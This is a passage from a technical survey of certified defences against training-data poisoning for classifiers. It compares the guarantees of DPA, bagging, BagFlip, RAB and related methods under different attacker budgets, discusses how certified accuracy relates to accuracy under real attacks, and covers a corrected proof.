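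One version combines DPA with Gaussian noise (random noise that follows a bell curve) on the test image. Suppose the training data is split into N parts, and the attacker makes R changes to it and moves the test image by a distance d. The changes to the training data affect a randomly chosen model with probability at most R/N, and the proof assumes that an affected model's vote is lost. The other models can change their votes only because of the altered test image, and the noise limits this effect.

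With two labels, let p be the winning label's share of the vote before the attack and σ the size of the noise. The winner's share after the attack is then at least

(1 − R/N) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − R/N)) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The prediction is certified if this bound is above one half.

For an ensemble with 100 parts and a winning share of 90%, the formula gives the following limits, leaving out the allowance for estimating the vote from samples:

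| Changes to the training data, R | Largest certified distance for the test image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ |
| 40 | none |

Changes to the training set and changes to the test image use up the same lead. If the attacker leaves the test image alone, the lead of 80 votes covers up to 39 training changes, as it would in ordinary DPA. If they poison nothing, the whole lead protects against changes to the test image. With 30 training changes, the certified distance for the test image is less than half of what it is with no poisoning.

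In the theorem, an insertion, a deletion and a substitution each count as one change. But with Levine and Feizi's hash, substituting an example can affect two models, so a defender who uses that hash should count a substitution as two changes.

A second version replaces DPA with DP-SGD, a training method that caps the influence of each example and adds noise at every step. Insertions and deletions shift the outcome in different ways, so the certificate checks every split of the budget between them separately. A budget of 100 changes has 101 cases, from 100 deletions and no insertions to 100 insertions and no deletions. Checking each case takes more computation but gives a stronger guarantee than using one bound for all the splits. The defender also has to train many models to estimate the vote.

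The experiments produced joint certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They are not directly comparable with BagFlip's results on CIFAR-10, because the limit on the test image is a total distance across all pixels rather than a number of changed features. The models also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the certificates do not cover poisoning of that network. The charts plot certified accuracy against the number of training changes, with a separate curve for each distance the attacker may move the test image.

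## Feature edits within each example compared with unconstrained edits

The number of poisoned examples doesn't specify how much the attacker may change in each one. If an attacker poisons 300 MNIST images, the poisoning amount is 0.5% whether they alter one pixel in each image or replace the images with other pictures. Some certificates cover only the one-pixel attack, and their certified accuracy can stay high at much larger poisoning amounts than that of certificates covering both.

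### BagFlip's sets of allowed edits

Zhang and colleagues use F_s to denote an attacker who may change up to s features in each poisoned example but not its label. If every pixel is either black or white, F_1 lets the attacker flip one pixel per poisoned image. F_∞ allows any number of feature changes. In FL_s, the label counts as one more feature, so under FL_1 the attacker may change one pixel or the label of each poisoned image, but not both.

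The poisoning amount R limits how many examples an attacker can poison, whichever set applies. At R = 0.5% on MNIST, an attacker can change at most 300 pixels in the whole training set under F_1 and at most 235,200 under F_∞.

### Why noise helps only against small edits

Assuming that the edits are small does not strengthen plain bagging's guarantee, because its proof must cover the contrived learner described earlier, which switches its vote whenever its subsample contains a poisoned example.

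BagFlip adds noise to limit how reliably any learning algorithm can react to a small edit. It draws k training examples at random, as bagging does. Each feature of each drawn example then keeps its value with probability ρ (0.8 in BagFlip-0.8) and otherwise switches to a different value at random. Against a trigger-less attacker under F_s, BagFlip adds no noise to the labels or the test input.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proof with a training set of two images, each a single black or white pixel. Each subsample contains one image, and ρ is 0.8. Suppose the attacker flips the pixel in image 2. The attack changes the probability of each possible subsample as follows, where "original" means the colour before the attack:

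| Image drawn | Colour after noise | Probability without the attack | Probability with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | Opposite | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | Original | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | Opposite | 10% | 40% |

Suppose the winning label gets 95% of the votes without the attack. In the worst case, all of the other 5% come from the last row, which the attack makes four times as likely. Those votes then grow to 20%, leaving the winner with 80%. Without noise, image 2 makes up half of all subsamples, and the attacker might change all of those votes. The winner could then fall to 45% and lose its majority.

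For a real dataset, the proof ranks all possible subsamples by how much more likely the attack makes them, and assumes that the opposing votes come from the subsamples whose likelihood grows most. Editing one black-or-white pixel can make a noisy image at most four times as likely, but editing eight can raise that factor to 4^8, or 65,536, so even a tiny share of opposing votes could become a majority.

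A simpler but weaker bound, which follows from Rose and Oprea's framework, shows how quickly the benefit fades. Noise makes the edited and unedited versions of an image overlap, in the sense that both can produce the same noisy picture. If the overlap is 40%, the attacker can affect at most 60% of the votes from subsamples that contain one edited image. The prediction stays the same if

gap > 2 · Σ P(c) · (1 − overlap_c),

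where the gap is the winner's lead over the runner-up, P(c) is the probability that a subsample contains c edited images, and overlap_c is the overlap when there are c of them. The sum runs over c = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without noise the overlap is always zero, and the condition becomes the one for plain bagging.

The table applies this bound to the earlier MNIST example, with 60,000 training images, subsamples of 100 and a gap of 80 percentage points. Pixels are black or white, and ρ is 0.8.

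| Pixels the attacker may edit per image | Overlap for one edited image | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | about 610 |
| 2 | 40% | about 530 |
| 4 | 21% | about 390 |
| 8 | 7% | about 330 |
| Any number | 0% | 305 |

The radii for one and two pixels differ even though the overlaps are equal, because some subsamples contain several edited images. BagFlip's full proof can certify more than this bound, especially when the vote is nearly unanimous. The table also holds the gap fixed, although noise makes images harder to classify and may shrink the gap.

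Rose and Oprea found that the full proof is also somewhat conservative. It covers even a learning algorithm that is told which training examples each subsample contains, as in the table with two images. A real learning algorithm receives only the noisy data, so BagFlip may be more robust than its certificates show.

### The MNIST results

Zhang and colleagues tested plain bagging and two noise levels of BagFlip on MNIST, always with subsamples of 100 images.

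| Method | Clean accuracy | F_1, R = 0.5% | F_1, R = 1.0% | F_1, R = 2.0% | F_∞, R = 0.27% | F_∞, R = 0.53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 94.54% | 66.84% | 0% | 0% | 85.45% | 61.46% |
| BagFlip-0.9 | 93.62% | 75.95% | 27.73% | 0% | 83.62% | 56.65% |
| BagFlip-0.8 | 90.72% | 73.94% | 46.20% | 24.23% | 74.50% | 39.21% |

Bagging has the same curve for limited and unconstrained edits because its proof does not depend on edit size. Its certified accuracy falls from 66.84% in the R = 0.5% column to 61.46% in the R = 0.53% column only because the attacker can poison about 20 more images. BagFlip-0.8 falls from 73.94% to 39.21% between the same columns, mostly because the limit on edits is lifted.

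Under F_1, BagFlip-0.9 has higher certified accuracy than bagging once R exceeds 0.19%, and BagFlip-0.8 still certifies some images at R = 2.5%, far above the largest R at which bagging certifies any. Under F_∞, bagging has higher certified accuracy than both versions of BagFlip at every R. BagFlip's noise still lowers accuracy in this setting but adds almost nothing to the strength of the proof.

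The charts of these results are easy to misread because Zhang and colleagues plot F_1 and F_∞ side by side on different scales. The F_1 axis runs past 2%, while the F_∞ axis runs only a little past 0.6%. Bagging's curve is the same in both charts, but it looks short and steep under F_1 and long and gentle under F_∞. The different scales also make BagFlip's curves for F_1 and F_∞ look closer together than they are.

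Zhang and colleagues also tested BagFlip-0.8 on MNIST with s = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and certified accuracy fell steadily as s rose. At s = 8 the curve almost coincides with the one for F_∞, and bagging does better from there on. Eight pixels are about 1% of an MNIST image, so BagFlip's advantage depends on a very tight limit on how many features an attacker can change in each example. By comparison, the malware backdoor described at the start overwrote 17 features in each poisoned file.

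On the malware dataset EMBER, at a poisoning amount of R = 0.20%, BagFlip-0.95 has a certified accuracy of 57.36% under F_1 and 30.36% under F_∞. Plain bagging with the same subsample size has 0%, so BagFlip does better on this dataset even when the attacker may rewrite all the features. The noise can hardly help the proof in that case, so it probably made the models' votes agree more often.

### Which curves can be compared

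A certificate for one set of edits also holds for any subset, because the proof already covers every dataset an attacker could produce with the edits in that subset. It is not guaranteed to hold for a larger set, because the additional edits can produce datasets that the proof doesn't cover.

F_1 is a subset of F_2, and so on up to F_∞. FL_1 contains F_1 and also allows label flips. Bagging's certificates cover an attacker who can change the features and label of each poisoned example in any way, so they hold for all of these sets.

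This rule sometimes lets us compare two defenses without a new experiment. At R = 0.13%, bagging has a certified accuracy of 90.83% against unconstrained edits, so its certified accuracy against one-pixel edits (F_1) is at least 90.83%. BagFlip-0.8's certified accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 90.72% against any attacker. Bagging therefore has the stronger guarantee under F_1 as well, although the published table has no F_1 result for that R.

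Under F_1, BagFlip-0.8 has a higher certified accuracy than bagging at the same poisoning amount, 73.94% compared with 66.84%. Under F_∞, where an attacker can rewrite whole images, bagging has the higher certified accuracy. Results for the smaller set of edits therefore can't establish which method is better for the larger set.

The rule also lets us compare methods that count changes differently on the same chart. On MNIST, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) with 1,200 parts certifies half the test set against at most 224 modified images, so its certified accuracy at R = 0.5%, or 300 images, is below 50%. DPA's certificates hold for unconstrained edits, so its certified accuracy is also a valid lower bound on its accuracy under F_1. BagFlip-0.8 has a higher certified accuracy there, at 73.94%. DPA might still resist one-pixel edits better in practice, because its proof does not take into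 account how small they are.

BagFlip itself relies on the rule when an attacker has different limits for training examples and the test input. If the attacker can change one pixel in each training image and three in the test image, BagFlip has to certify against three in both. The certificate is valid, but its radius is smaller because it also covers training edits the attacker cannot make.

### Limiting the distance instead of the number of features

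An attacker may prefer to change many pixels slightly, which F_s does not describe well. The usual alternative is a limit on the L2 distance between the original and edited images, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a distance of 1 allows any of these edits:

- turning one black pixel white,
- changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each,
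- changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 1/28, or about nine of the usual 255 grey levels.

The largest possible distance between two MNIST images is √784 = 28.

Changing s pixels moves an image by at most √s, so a certificate for distance 1 covers F_1 and one for distance 2 covers F_4. A certificate for F_s does not cover a distance-limited attacker unless s is the total number of pixels, because even a tiny distance limit allows slight changes to every pixel. Rose and Oprea conclude that BagFlip cannot certify more than bagging against a distance-limited attacker.

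The same mismatch affects the comparison of BagFlip with RAB in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues treated one-pixel edits and edits up to distance 1 as the same set, but the second set is much larger. RAB's certificates covered that larger set, so the comparison somewhat favoured BagFlip.

In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a method that handles distance limits directly. It draws subsamples as bagging does and adds Gaussian noise of size σ to every pixel. The attacker has the four limits described earlier, including limits on how many examples can be poisoned and how far each can move.

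For Gaussian noise, the overlap in the simple bound has a closed form. If a subsample contains c edited images, each moved by a distance ε, the overlap is

overlap_c = 2 · Φ(−√c · ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. With σ = 0.5, the overlap for one edited image is 32% at distance 1 but only 5% at distance 2. The MNIST example with a gap of 80 points then gives these radii:

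| Largest distance each edited image may move | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 960 images |
| 1 | about 460 images |
| 2 | about 320 images |
| No limit | 305 images |

Rose and Oprea's experiments follow the same pattern. They trained 10,000 models on MNIST, each on a subsample of 100 images, with σ = 0.5. Limiting each edit to distance 1 greatly enlarged the certified radii compared with no limit, but limiting it to distance 2 made almost no difference.

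More noise could hide larger edits, but σ has to grow in proportion to the size of the edit, and the images soon become impossible to classify. For larger edits, Rose and Oprea recommend bagging without feature noise.

The best noise also depends on how the limit measures distance. Gaussian noise worked best for L2 distance and for a cap on the change to each pixel. For a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, uniform noise was competitive up to R = 1.2%. Laplace noise was marginally better than Gaussian under that limit from R = 1.5%.

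Label noise helped less often. When the attacker could change both labels and features, Rose and Oprea randomly changed 10% of the training labels, which beat plain bagging only on tasks with two classes. For the digits 1 and 7, strong noise gave certificates for poisoning up to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea suggest that label noise is more harmful because each example has only one label, whereas a noisy image still has many informative pixels. BagFlip cannot certify label changes on ten-digit data with black-and-white pixels, because its proof requires features and labels to have the same number of possible values.

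### Reporting a region instead of one radius

Instead of a single radius, Rose and Oprea propose reporting a robustness region, which is a set of combinations of limits. The last table gives four points on the edge of this region for one test image.

A separate maximum for each limit would be misleading. In the example, the method certifies 460 edited images at distance 1 and 320 at distance 2. Someone told only that it can handle 460 images and distance 2 might assume that it can handle both together, but the region shows that it cannot.

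For regions, certified accuracy at a given combination of limits is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and whose region contains that combination. A full chart would need an axis for each limit, so Rose and Oprea draw ordinary curves against R, one for each distance. These curves are easier to read than a four-dimensional region, as long as they include a distance large enough for the attacker the defender expects.

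Computing certificates for many edit sizes can be slow. BagFlip looks up each radius in a precomputed table. On MNIST, preparing the table takes 85 hours on one processor core with the exact proof, or two hours with a slightly looser version. Bagging's table takes 16 seconds. Rose and Oprea obtain the same certificates as BagFlip with a calculation whose running time depends on the number of edited features instead of the total number, so it is much faster for small edits.

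They also compared their method with RAB on backdoor attacks against the digits 1 and 7, letting the attacker move each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of 1. RAB had no useful certified accuracy beyond R = 0.5% (65 of the 13,007 training images), while their method still had more than 45% at R = 2% (260 images).

### Budgets for the whole training set

RAB falls behind in this comparison partly because it has no separate limit on the number of poisoned images. As *RAB* explains, the method adds Gaussian noise to every training image and trains many models, each on a complete noisy copy of the training set. Let δ_i be the edit to image i, and ‖δ_i‖ the distance it moves the image. A prediction is certified against every attack with

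√(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_n‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's.

With σ = 1 and a vote of 99.9% to 0.1%, the total budget is 3.09. The attacker can use it all on one image or divide it among many. Moving nine images by 1 each uses 3 of the budget, since √9 = 3. If the attacker edits 300 images equally, each can move by only 0.18, which is less than two grey levels per pixel when spread evenly over an MNIST image.

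To cover 260 training images and the test image, each moved by 1, the budget would have to be √261, or about 16.2. With the same vote, σ would have to be at least 5.2, more than five times the difference between black and white. RAB's noise has to hide all 260 edits. In Rose and Oprea's experiment, each subsample had 100 images, so at R = 2% it contained only about two poisoned ones on average, and moderate noise can hide two small edits.

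RAB's guarantee also does not cover label changes. It compares the poisoned training set with one that has the same labels but no planted patterns. Any labels the attacker flipped are therefore in both sets, so the certificate does not show that the flips were harmless.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, also use a budget for the whole training set. They add Gaussian noise to the images, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images back into realistic ones. They train many classifiers on the denoised copies and combine their predictions by vote. For their certificates, they trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at about 15 seconds each. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. The certificates don't cover poisoning of the diffusion model itself.

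Hong and colleagues describe the budget as the sum of the edits to all images, whereas RAB takes the square root of the sum of squares. The two measures can differ greatly for the same attack. In their attack experiments, Hong and colleagues edited 500 CIFAR-10 images by distances of 3.5 to 6.5 each. With a distance of 3.5 per image, the sum is 1,750 and RAB's measure is about 78.

The proof for Gaussian noise uses RAB's measure, the square root of the sum of the squared distances. This is never larger than the plain sum of the distances, so any attack within a budget by the plain sum is also within it by RAB's measure. By the containment rule, the certificate is valid for both. With σ = 1 and 99.9% of the vote, the certificate covers a total of 3.09, about one twenty-fifth of what this attack uses even by RAB's measure.

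### What unit conversion costs

Converting a certificate from one kind of budget to another is valid only if the original budget allows every attack that the new one allows. Meeting this condition can leave a strong-looking certificate almost useless.

Jia and colleagues had to make such a conversion when they compared bagging with the method by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The older method adds noise by flipping labels, and Jia and colleagues extended the noise to features. Its certificate then covers F changed values anywhere in the training set, counting both features and labels. An example with d features and one label has d + 1 values, and an attacker who may rewrite it can change them all. The certificate therefore covers only

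⌊F / (d + 1)⌋

whole examples. An MNIST image has d = 784, so rewriting one image and its label uses up 785 changes. A certificate for F = 784 covers 784 images with one changed pixel each, but not a single rewritten image with a new label. To cover 50 rewritten examples, F would have to be 39,250.

On the digits 1 and 7, the converted method had a certified accuracy of zero at 50 poisoned examples, while bagging had 96.95%. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can rewrite examples, but it doesn't show that the older method is useless against scattered changes to single pixels.

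The opposite conversion also weakens the guarantee. A bagging certificate for 50 examples covers any number of changes inside those 50, but it does not cover 51 images with one altered pixel each. As a budget of changed values for the whole dataset, it therefore covers only 50 changes. Each example has 785 values, so converting that budget back gives a certificate for ⌊50/785⌋ = 0 examples.

The table lists safe conversions for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last three rows assume that labels stay the same.

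| What the certificate covers | What it also covers |
|---|---|
| F changed values in the whole dataset | ⌊F/(d + 1)⌋ rewritten examples |
| r rewritten examples | r changed values in the whole dataset |
| A total distance below T, by RAB's measure | r images moved by ε each, if r < (T/ε)² |
| A total distance below T, by RAB's measure | r images with any feature edits, if r < T²/d |
| A distance of ε per image | A change of ε/√d to every pixel |

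To cover arbitrary changes to a single MNIST image, a certificate needs a total distance budget of more than 28. Under RAB's formula, that would require a noise level σ above 9 when the winning class gets 99.9% of the vote. Distance-based certificates therefore give almost no protection against replaced images, even when they cover thousands of very faint edits.

### When small edits are a realistic assumption

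Sosnin and colleagues distinguish bounded attackers, who can move existing examples only a limited distance, from unbounded ones, who can put arbitrary examples into the training set. They associate unbounded attacks with weaknesses in how the defender collects data.

The assumption that edits are small is best justified when people inspect the dataset. Hong and colleagues note that labelled training sets are often fairly small, which makes tampering difficult. Clean-label attacks get around this difficulty by leaving the correct labels in place and adding changes too faint for a person to notice.

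Even then, published certificates may cover only edits that are too small. Hong and colleagues' attacks move each CIFAR-10 image by at least 3.5, seven times the 0.5 that Rose and Oprea allow in their CIFAR-10 backdoor experiments. Human inspection doesn't enforce a distance limit either, since shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can move it a long way in L2 distance without making it look suspicious.

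Some real backdoors use very few features. *RAB* cites patterns of one or four pixels, which would fit within F_1 or F_4 if the attacker left the labels alone. If the attacker also relabels the poisoned images, a one-pixel pattern needs a certificate for FL_2. What attackers usually do is also a poor basis for a threat model, because an attacker who knows that the defender has certified against one-pixel edits can change more pixels.

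A firm limit on edits requires some way to reject larger ones. A defender who had trusted originals to compare against could train on them instead, so the limit makes more sense when the trusted reference is less precise than the training data. For example, a factory might check detailed readings from an exposed sensor against those from a cruder, protected sensor and discard any that differ by more than a set tolerance. An attacker who controls the exposed sensor could then alter readings only within that tolerance.

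It is a poor assumption that attackers can make only small edits to examples in the malware feed, because anyone can submit a complete file. An attacker might poison the feed with harmless programs that have only a few features changed. But if the original programs were never in the feed, each submission adds a new example instead of editing an existing one, and the attacker could just as easily submit an entirely different file.

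The feed therefore needs certificates that cover insertions, such as those from DPA or bagging's insertion formula. Rose and Oprea's threat model excludes insertions. BagFlip's certificates also cover only modified examples, so even its lower EMBER figure, 30.36% under F_∞ at R = 0.20%, does not apply to new submissions.

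## How far certified accuracy lies from accuracy under a real attack

Suppose a malware detector has a certified accuracy of 60% against 20 poisoned training files, and the strongest attack anyone has tried with 20 files leaves it 85% accurate. The strongest possible attack of that size would leave it between 60% and 85% accurate. We can't tell from these two figures whether the proof is weak, the attack is weak, or both.

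At any poisoning amount, four quantities always come in the same order:

certified accuracy

≤ share of test inputs that are labelled correctly and that no allowed attack can change

≤ accuracy after the most damaging single attack

≤ accuracy after the attack that actually happens.

Certified accuracy is lower than the share of inputs that are safe if the method proves a smaller radius than some inputs actually have. Accuracy after the worst attack can be higher than that share, because one poisoned training set may not break every vulnerable input at once. Accuracy under a real attack can be higher still, because the attacker may not find the worst attack.

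### One poisoned training set for every test input

The usual formula for certified accuracy checks each test input separately. An input doesn't count if some set of poisoned examples could change its predicted label, even if those examples would leave every other input alone. A real attacker has to choose a single set of poisoned examples, and the defender uses the resulting classifier on every input.

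Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, start from the lowest accuracy that a single poisoned dataset can cause. In the notation used earlier, this is

min over D′ in S(D, r) of (1/m) · Σ 1[A(D′, x_i) = y_i].

They call this minimum the certified accuracy and treat the usual formula as a lower bound on it. In their example, an attacker who can poison three training examples can make the classifier mislabel either of two correctly labelled test inputs, but not both at once. Certifying each input separately gives a certified accuracy of 0, while certifying them jointly gives 1/2.

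The classifier in this example labels an input by a majority vote among the training examples within a fixed distance of it. Suppose the right label leads by five votes for both a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8. Replacing a neighbour that votes for the right label with one that votes for the runner-up cuts the lead by two. Three replacements turn a lead of five into a deficit of one, so the attacker can make the classifier mislabel either digit.

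Breaking both is harder. At best, the attacker's three new images lie close to both digits and vote against both, which cuts each lead from five to two. Removing the remaining leads would take four removals, two neighbours labelled 3 and two labelled 8, but the budget allows only three.

The argument works only if the two inputs have different predicted labels, since otherwise one removed image could count against both. The researchers therefore divide the MNIST test set into groups of at most ten images, each with a different predicted label. With 1,000 poisoned training images, joint certificates raised this classifier's certified accuracy by 15.1%. The proof does not work for the more familiar k-nearest-neighbours method, which always counts the k closest examples. In that method, an inserted image also pushes out an old neighbour, so the right label can lose votes even if no images are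 removed.

A joint certificate is less specific than a separate one. It proves that at least one of the two digits keeps its correct label, but not which one.

The same reasoning applies to voting ensembles. Suppose three models, each trained on its own part of the data, classify three files:

| File | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong |
| B | wrong | right | right |
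| C | right | wrong | right |

An attacker who controls one model can overturn the majority on any given file, so certified accuracy at r = 1 is zero. But controlling model 1 breaks only files A and C, and controlling either of the other two models also leaves one file intact. A collective certificate, which covers the whole test set at once, therefore certifies an accuracy of 1/3.

Chen and colleagues calculated collective certificates for bagging on 10,000 test predictions. At the smallest poisoning amount they report, certifying each prediction separately showed that 2,737 of plain bagging's predictions were stable, whether right or wrong. The collective certificate raised this number to 3,621. At twice that amount of poisoning, neither method certified any predictions.

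Their hash bagging, which controls how many models each training example can reach, had 8,393 stable predictions by the collective count at the smallest attack budget. Changing the ensemble therefore helped much more than changing the certificate. The benefit of collective certificates for hash bagging also shrank as the attacker's budget grew, from a 9.67% reduction in the number of predictions at risk at the smallest budget to under 1% at six times that budget.

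*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, which also offers a collective certificate, notes that collective and separate certificates cover the same threat model. They differ only in that the separate calculation allows a different allocation of the attacker's budget for each input, while the collective one requires a single allocation for all inputs.

An attacker who wants one piece of malware to pass can use the whole poisoning budget on it, so the separate certificate for that input is the relevant one. The collective figure is more useful to a defender concerned with the detector's overall accuracy.

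### How much poisoning the base classifiers can withstand

Even for a single test input, a voting proof can certify a radius much smaller than the true one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the assumption that one flipped label can change any base classifier's vote, and their median radius on CIFAR-10 is larger with 10 parts (219 flips) than with 1,000 (173 flips). The difference is greater on MNIST, where the median is 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

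The main results are for very wide neural networks with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits individual training examples. Such a network behaves like a weighted vote among the training examples, with weights that depend on how the training images relate to the test image. In the certified versions, the weights do not depend on the labels, so with two classes the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction.

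For example, suppose five training images contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1 to the score for the predicted label, a total of 10. Flipping an image's label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the label of the image that contributes 4 lowers the score to 2, and then flipping the label of the one that contributes 3 lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. No single flip lowers the score by more than 8, so the exact radius is 1.

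The standard voting proof is most pessimistic when there are few parts, because each base classifier then learns from many labels and can withstand many flips. As the number of parts grows, each classifier learns from fewer labels, until a single flip can change its vote. EnsembleCert, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' voting method, then gives the same radii as the standard formula. For label flips, the formula's radii can therefore be accurate for an ensemble with many small parts but far too small for one with ten large parts.

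Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, one kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified nothing beyond 500 flipped labels, the ceiling when the training data is split into 1,000 parts. On the digits 1 and 7, a single model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the point where the best corresponding ensemble reached zero.

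Splitting the data may therefore make a classifier easier to certify but also easier to poison. But this depends on the base classifier. With very weak regularisation, the median radius at first rose with the number of parts. Strong regularisation can lower clean accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that clean accuracy stays competitive.

The certificates for these networks are exact only in the limit of infinite width. With high probability, the output of a network whose narrowest layer has w units differs from the infinite-width output by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. The constant is unknown, but without it the bound is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. A certificate computed at infinite width holds for a real network only if the winning label's lead stays larger than this difference under every allowed attack.

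### Bounds from attacks

A successful attack sets an upper bound on the true radius. If flipping 30 training labels changes a prediction, the true radius is at most 29. If a certificate also covers 12 flips, the true radius is between 12 and 29.

Which certificate an attack should be compared with depends on how researchers measure the attack's success. Researchers testing targeted attacks build a new poisoned dataset for each target. If they try every correctly classified test input and succeed on 40%, at most 60% of those inputs are safe. This result can be compared directly with the usual certified accuracy curve, which also gives the attacker a fresh budget for each input. An attack that poisons the data once and lowers accuracy on the whole test set should be compared with a collective certificate instead.

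A high average success rate may also come mainly from easy targets, in which case it provides little evidence about the true radii of the rest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use information from a cleanly trained model to predict which test inputs are easiest and hardest to poison. They argue that researchers should evaluate attacks on the hardest inputs.

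In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They calculate lower and upper bounds on how many training labels an attacker must flip before some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the test input the attacker's chosen label. For one handwritten 0, two flips were enough to make the label 4 possible.

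They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For a lower bound, they divide the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly for each part and add the results. Any successful attack on the full set must also succeed on each part, so the sum cannot exceed the true number.

For an upper bound, they add copies of the test input with the attacker's label, one more than the number of original training examples. They train a classifier on the enlarged set, check that it gives the test input that label, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Flipping the labels of those examples produces a dataset that the classifier fits perfectly.

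The researchers tested 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training examples. The table gives averages for four of them. The last column shows how often the test input received the attacker's label after they flipped the labels behind the upper bound and trained a new classifier.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
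| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Emo (text) | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 | 97% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |

On Census Income, the average upper bound is 29 times the average lower bound. The lower bound is zero for about 85% of test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them, so it's more useful for some inputs than you would expect from its average.

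The success rates in the last column are low because the upper bound shows only that a suitable linear classifier exists. Ordinary training may produce a different one that gets some of the flipped labels wrong. The upper bound therefore does not limit the radius of a particular training method. The lower bound does not certify a particular method either, since a trained classifier that doesn't fit every label might give the attacker's answer after fewer flips.

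Sosnin and colleagues avoid this problem by including the training procedure in the calculation. Their mixed-integer program has yes-or-no variables that record which examples the attacker changes, equations for every training step, and an objective such as the number of errors on the test set. A solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering an upper bound on the damage any attack could do.

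Every attack the solver finds is real and every bound it proves is a valid certificate, so together they give a range for the worst-case accuracy even if the solver runs out of time. If the best attack and the bound give the same accuracy, that is the exact worst case. The objective counts errors across the whole test set, so it also accounts for the attacker having to use the same poisoned dataset for every test input.

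The exact results cover only small linear models. The experiments used 80 to 320 training examples and limited each problem to one hour. On Halfmoons, a synthetic dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can handle 50,000 images because the weights in their method stay fixed when labels change, whereas in these experiments each flip can affect every later training step.

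Earlier weight-bounding methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in the earlier work. In such cases, a curve may be at zero only because the bounds are loose.

### Errors in the proofs

Certified accuracy is a lower bound only if the proof behind it is correct. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, derived pointwise certificates from differential privacy and reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% at r = 80 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The other methods they compared reached at most 27.23%. In May 2026, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identified an error in the theorem behind these certificates.

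The method uses noisy training of the same kind as DP-SGD, described earlier. Each step includes each example with a small probability q and adds Gaussian noise of size σ. In units of the cap on each example's influence, one example can move the update by at most 1. To certify against r poisoned examples, Liu and colleagues replaced q with

1 − (1 − q)^r,

the probability that a step includes at least one of them. But they left the noise at σ, as if several poisoned examples together could move the update no further than one. In fact, r examples can move it by up to r. The corrected theorem therefore replaces σ with σ/r, because noise of size σ hides a movement of r only as well as noise of size σ/r hides a movement of 1.

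The correction makes no difference at r = 1. At larger r, it weakens the privacy guarantee and can only lower the certified accuracy curve. The 52.21% figure at r = 80 therefore no longer has a valid proof. The 2026 experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they give no corrected value for Fashion-MNIST. The error does not affect the classifiers' predictions or clean accuracy, and it does not mean that an attack with 80 examples would succeed.

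The corrected theorem is pessimistic because it assumes that any step that includes one poisoned example includes all r of them. The 2026 method instead accounts for how many a step is likely to include. For example, with 60,000 training images, about 128 images per step and 80 inserted images, a step has a 15.7% chance of including at least one inserted image but only a 1.3% chance of including more than one.

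If the inserted images move the update by c, they can change the probability of any outcome of that step by at most 2Φ(c/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. Averaging over whether the step includes any inserted images gives these limits:

| Assumption about the inserted images in a step | Largest change in the probability of any outcome |
|---|---|
| Any number counts as one (original theorem) | 2.1 percentage points |
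| Any number counts as all 80 (corrected theorem) | 15.7 percentage points |
| Each possible number counts with its own probability | about 2.2 percentage points |

The original theorem sets the limit too low, though only slightly in this example. Small differences can add up over thousands of steps, so the table does not show how far the full curve would move. It does show why a better analysis might recover much of what the correction removes. The 2026 paper reports that its method improves on the earlier analysis.

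Experiments are unlikely to reveal this kind of error. To expose an invalid certificate, an attack would have to change a prediction while staying within that prediction's certified radius. If known attacks are much weaker than the worst case, they may all fail to do this even though the certificate is invalid.

### If the training data is already poisoned

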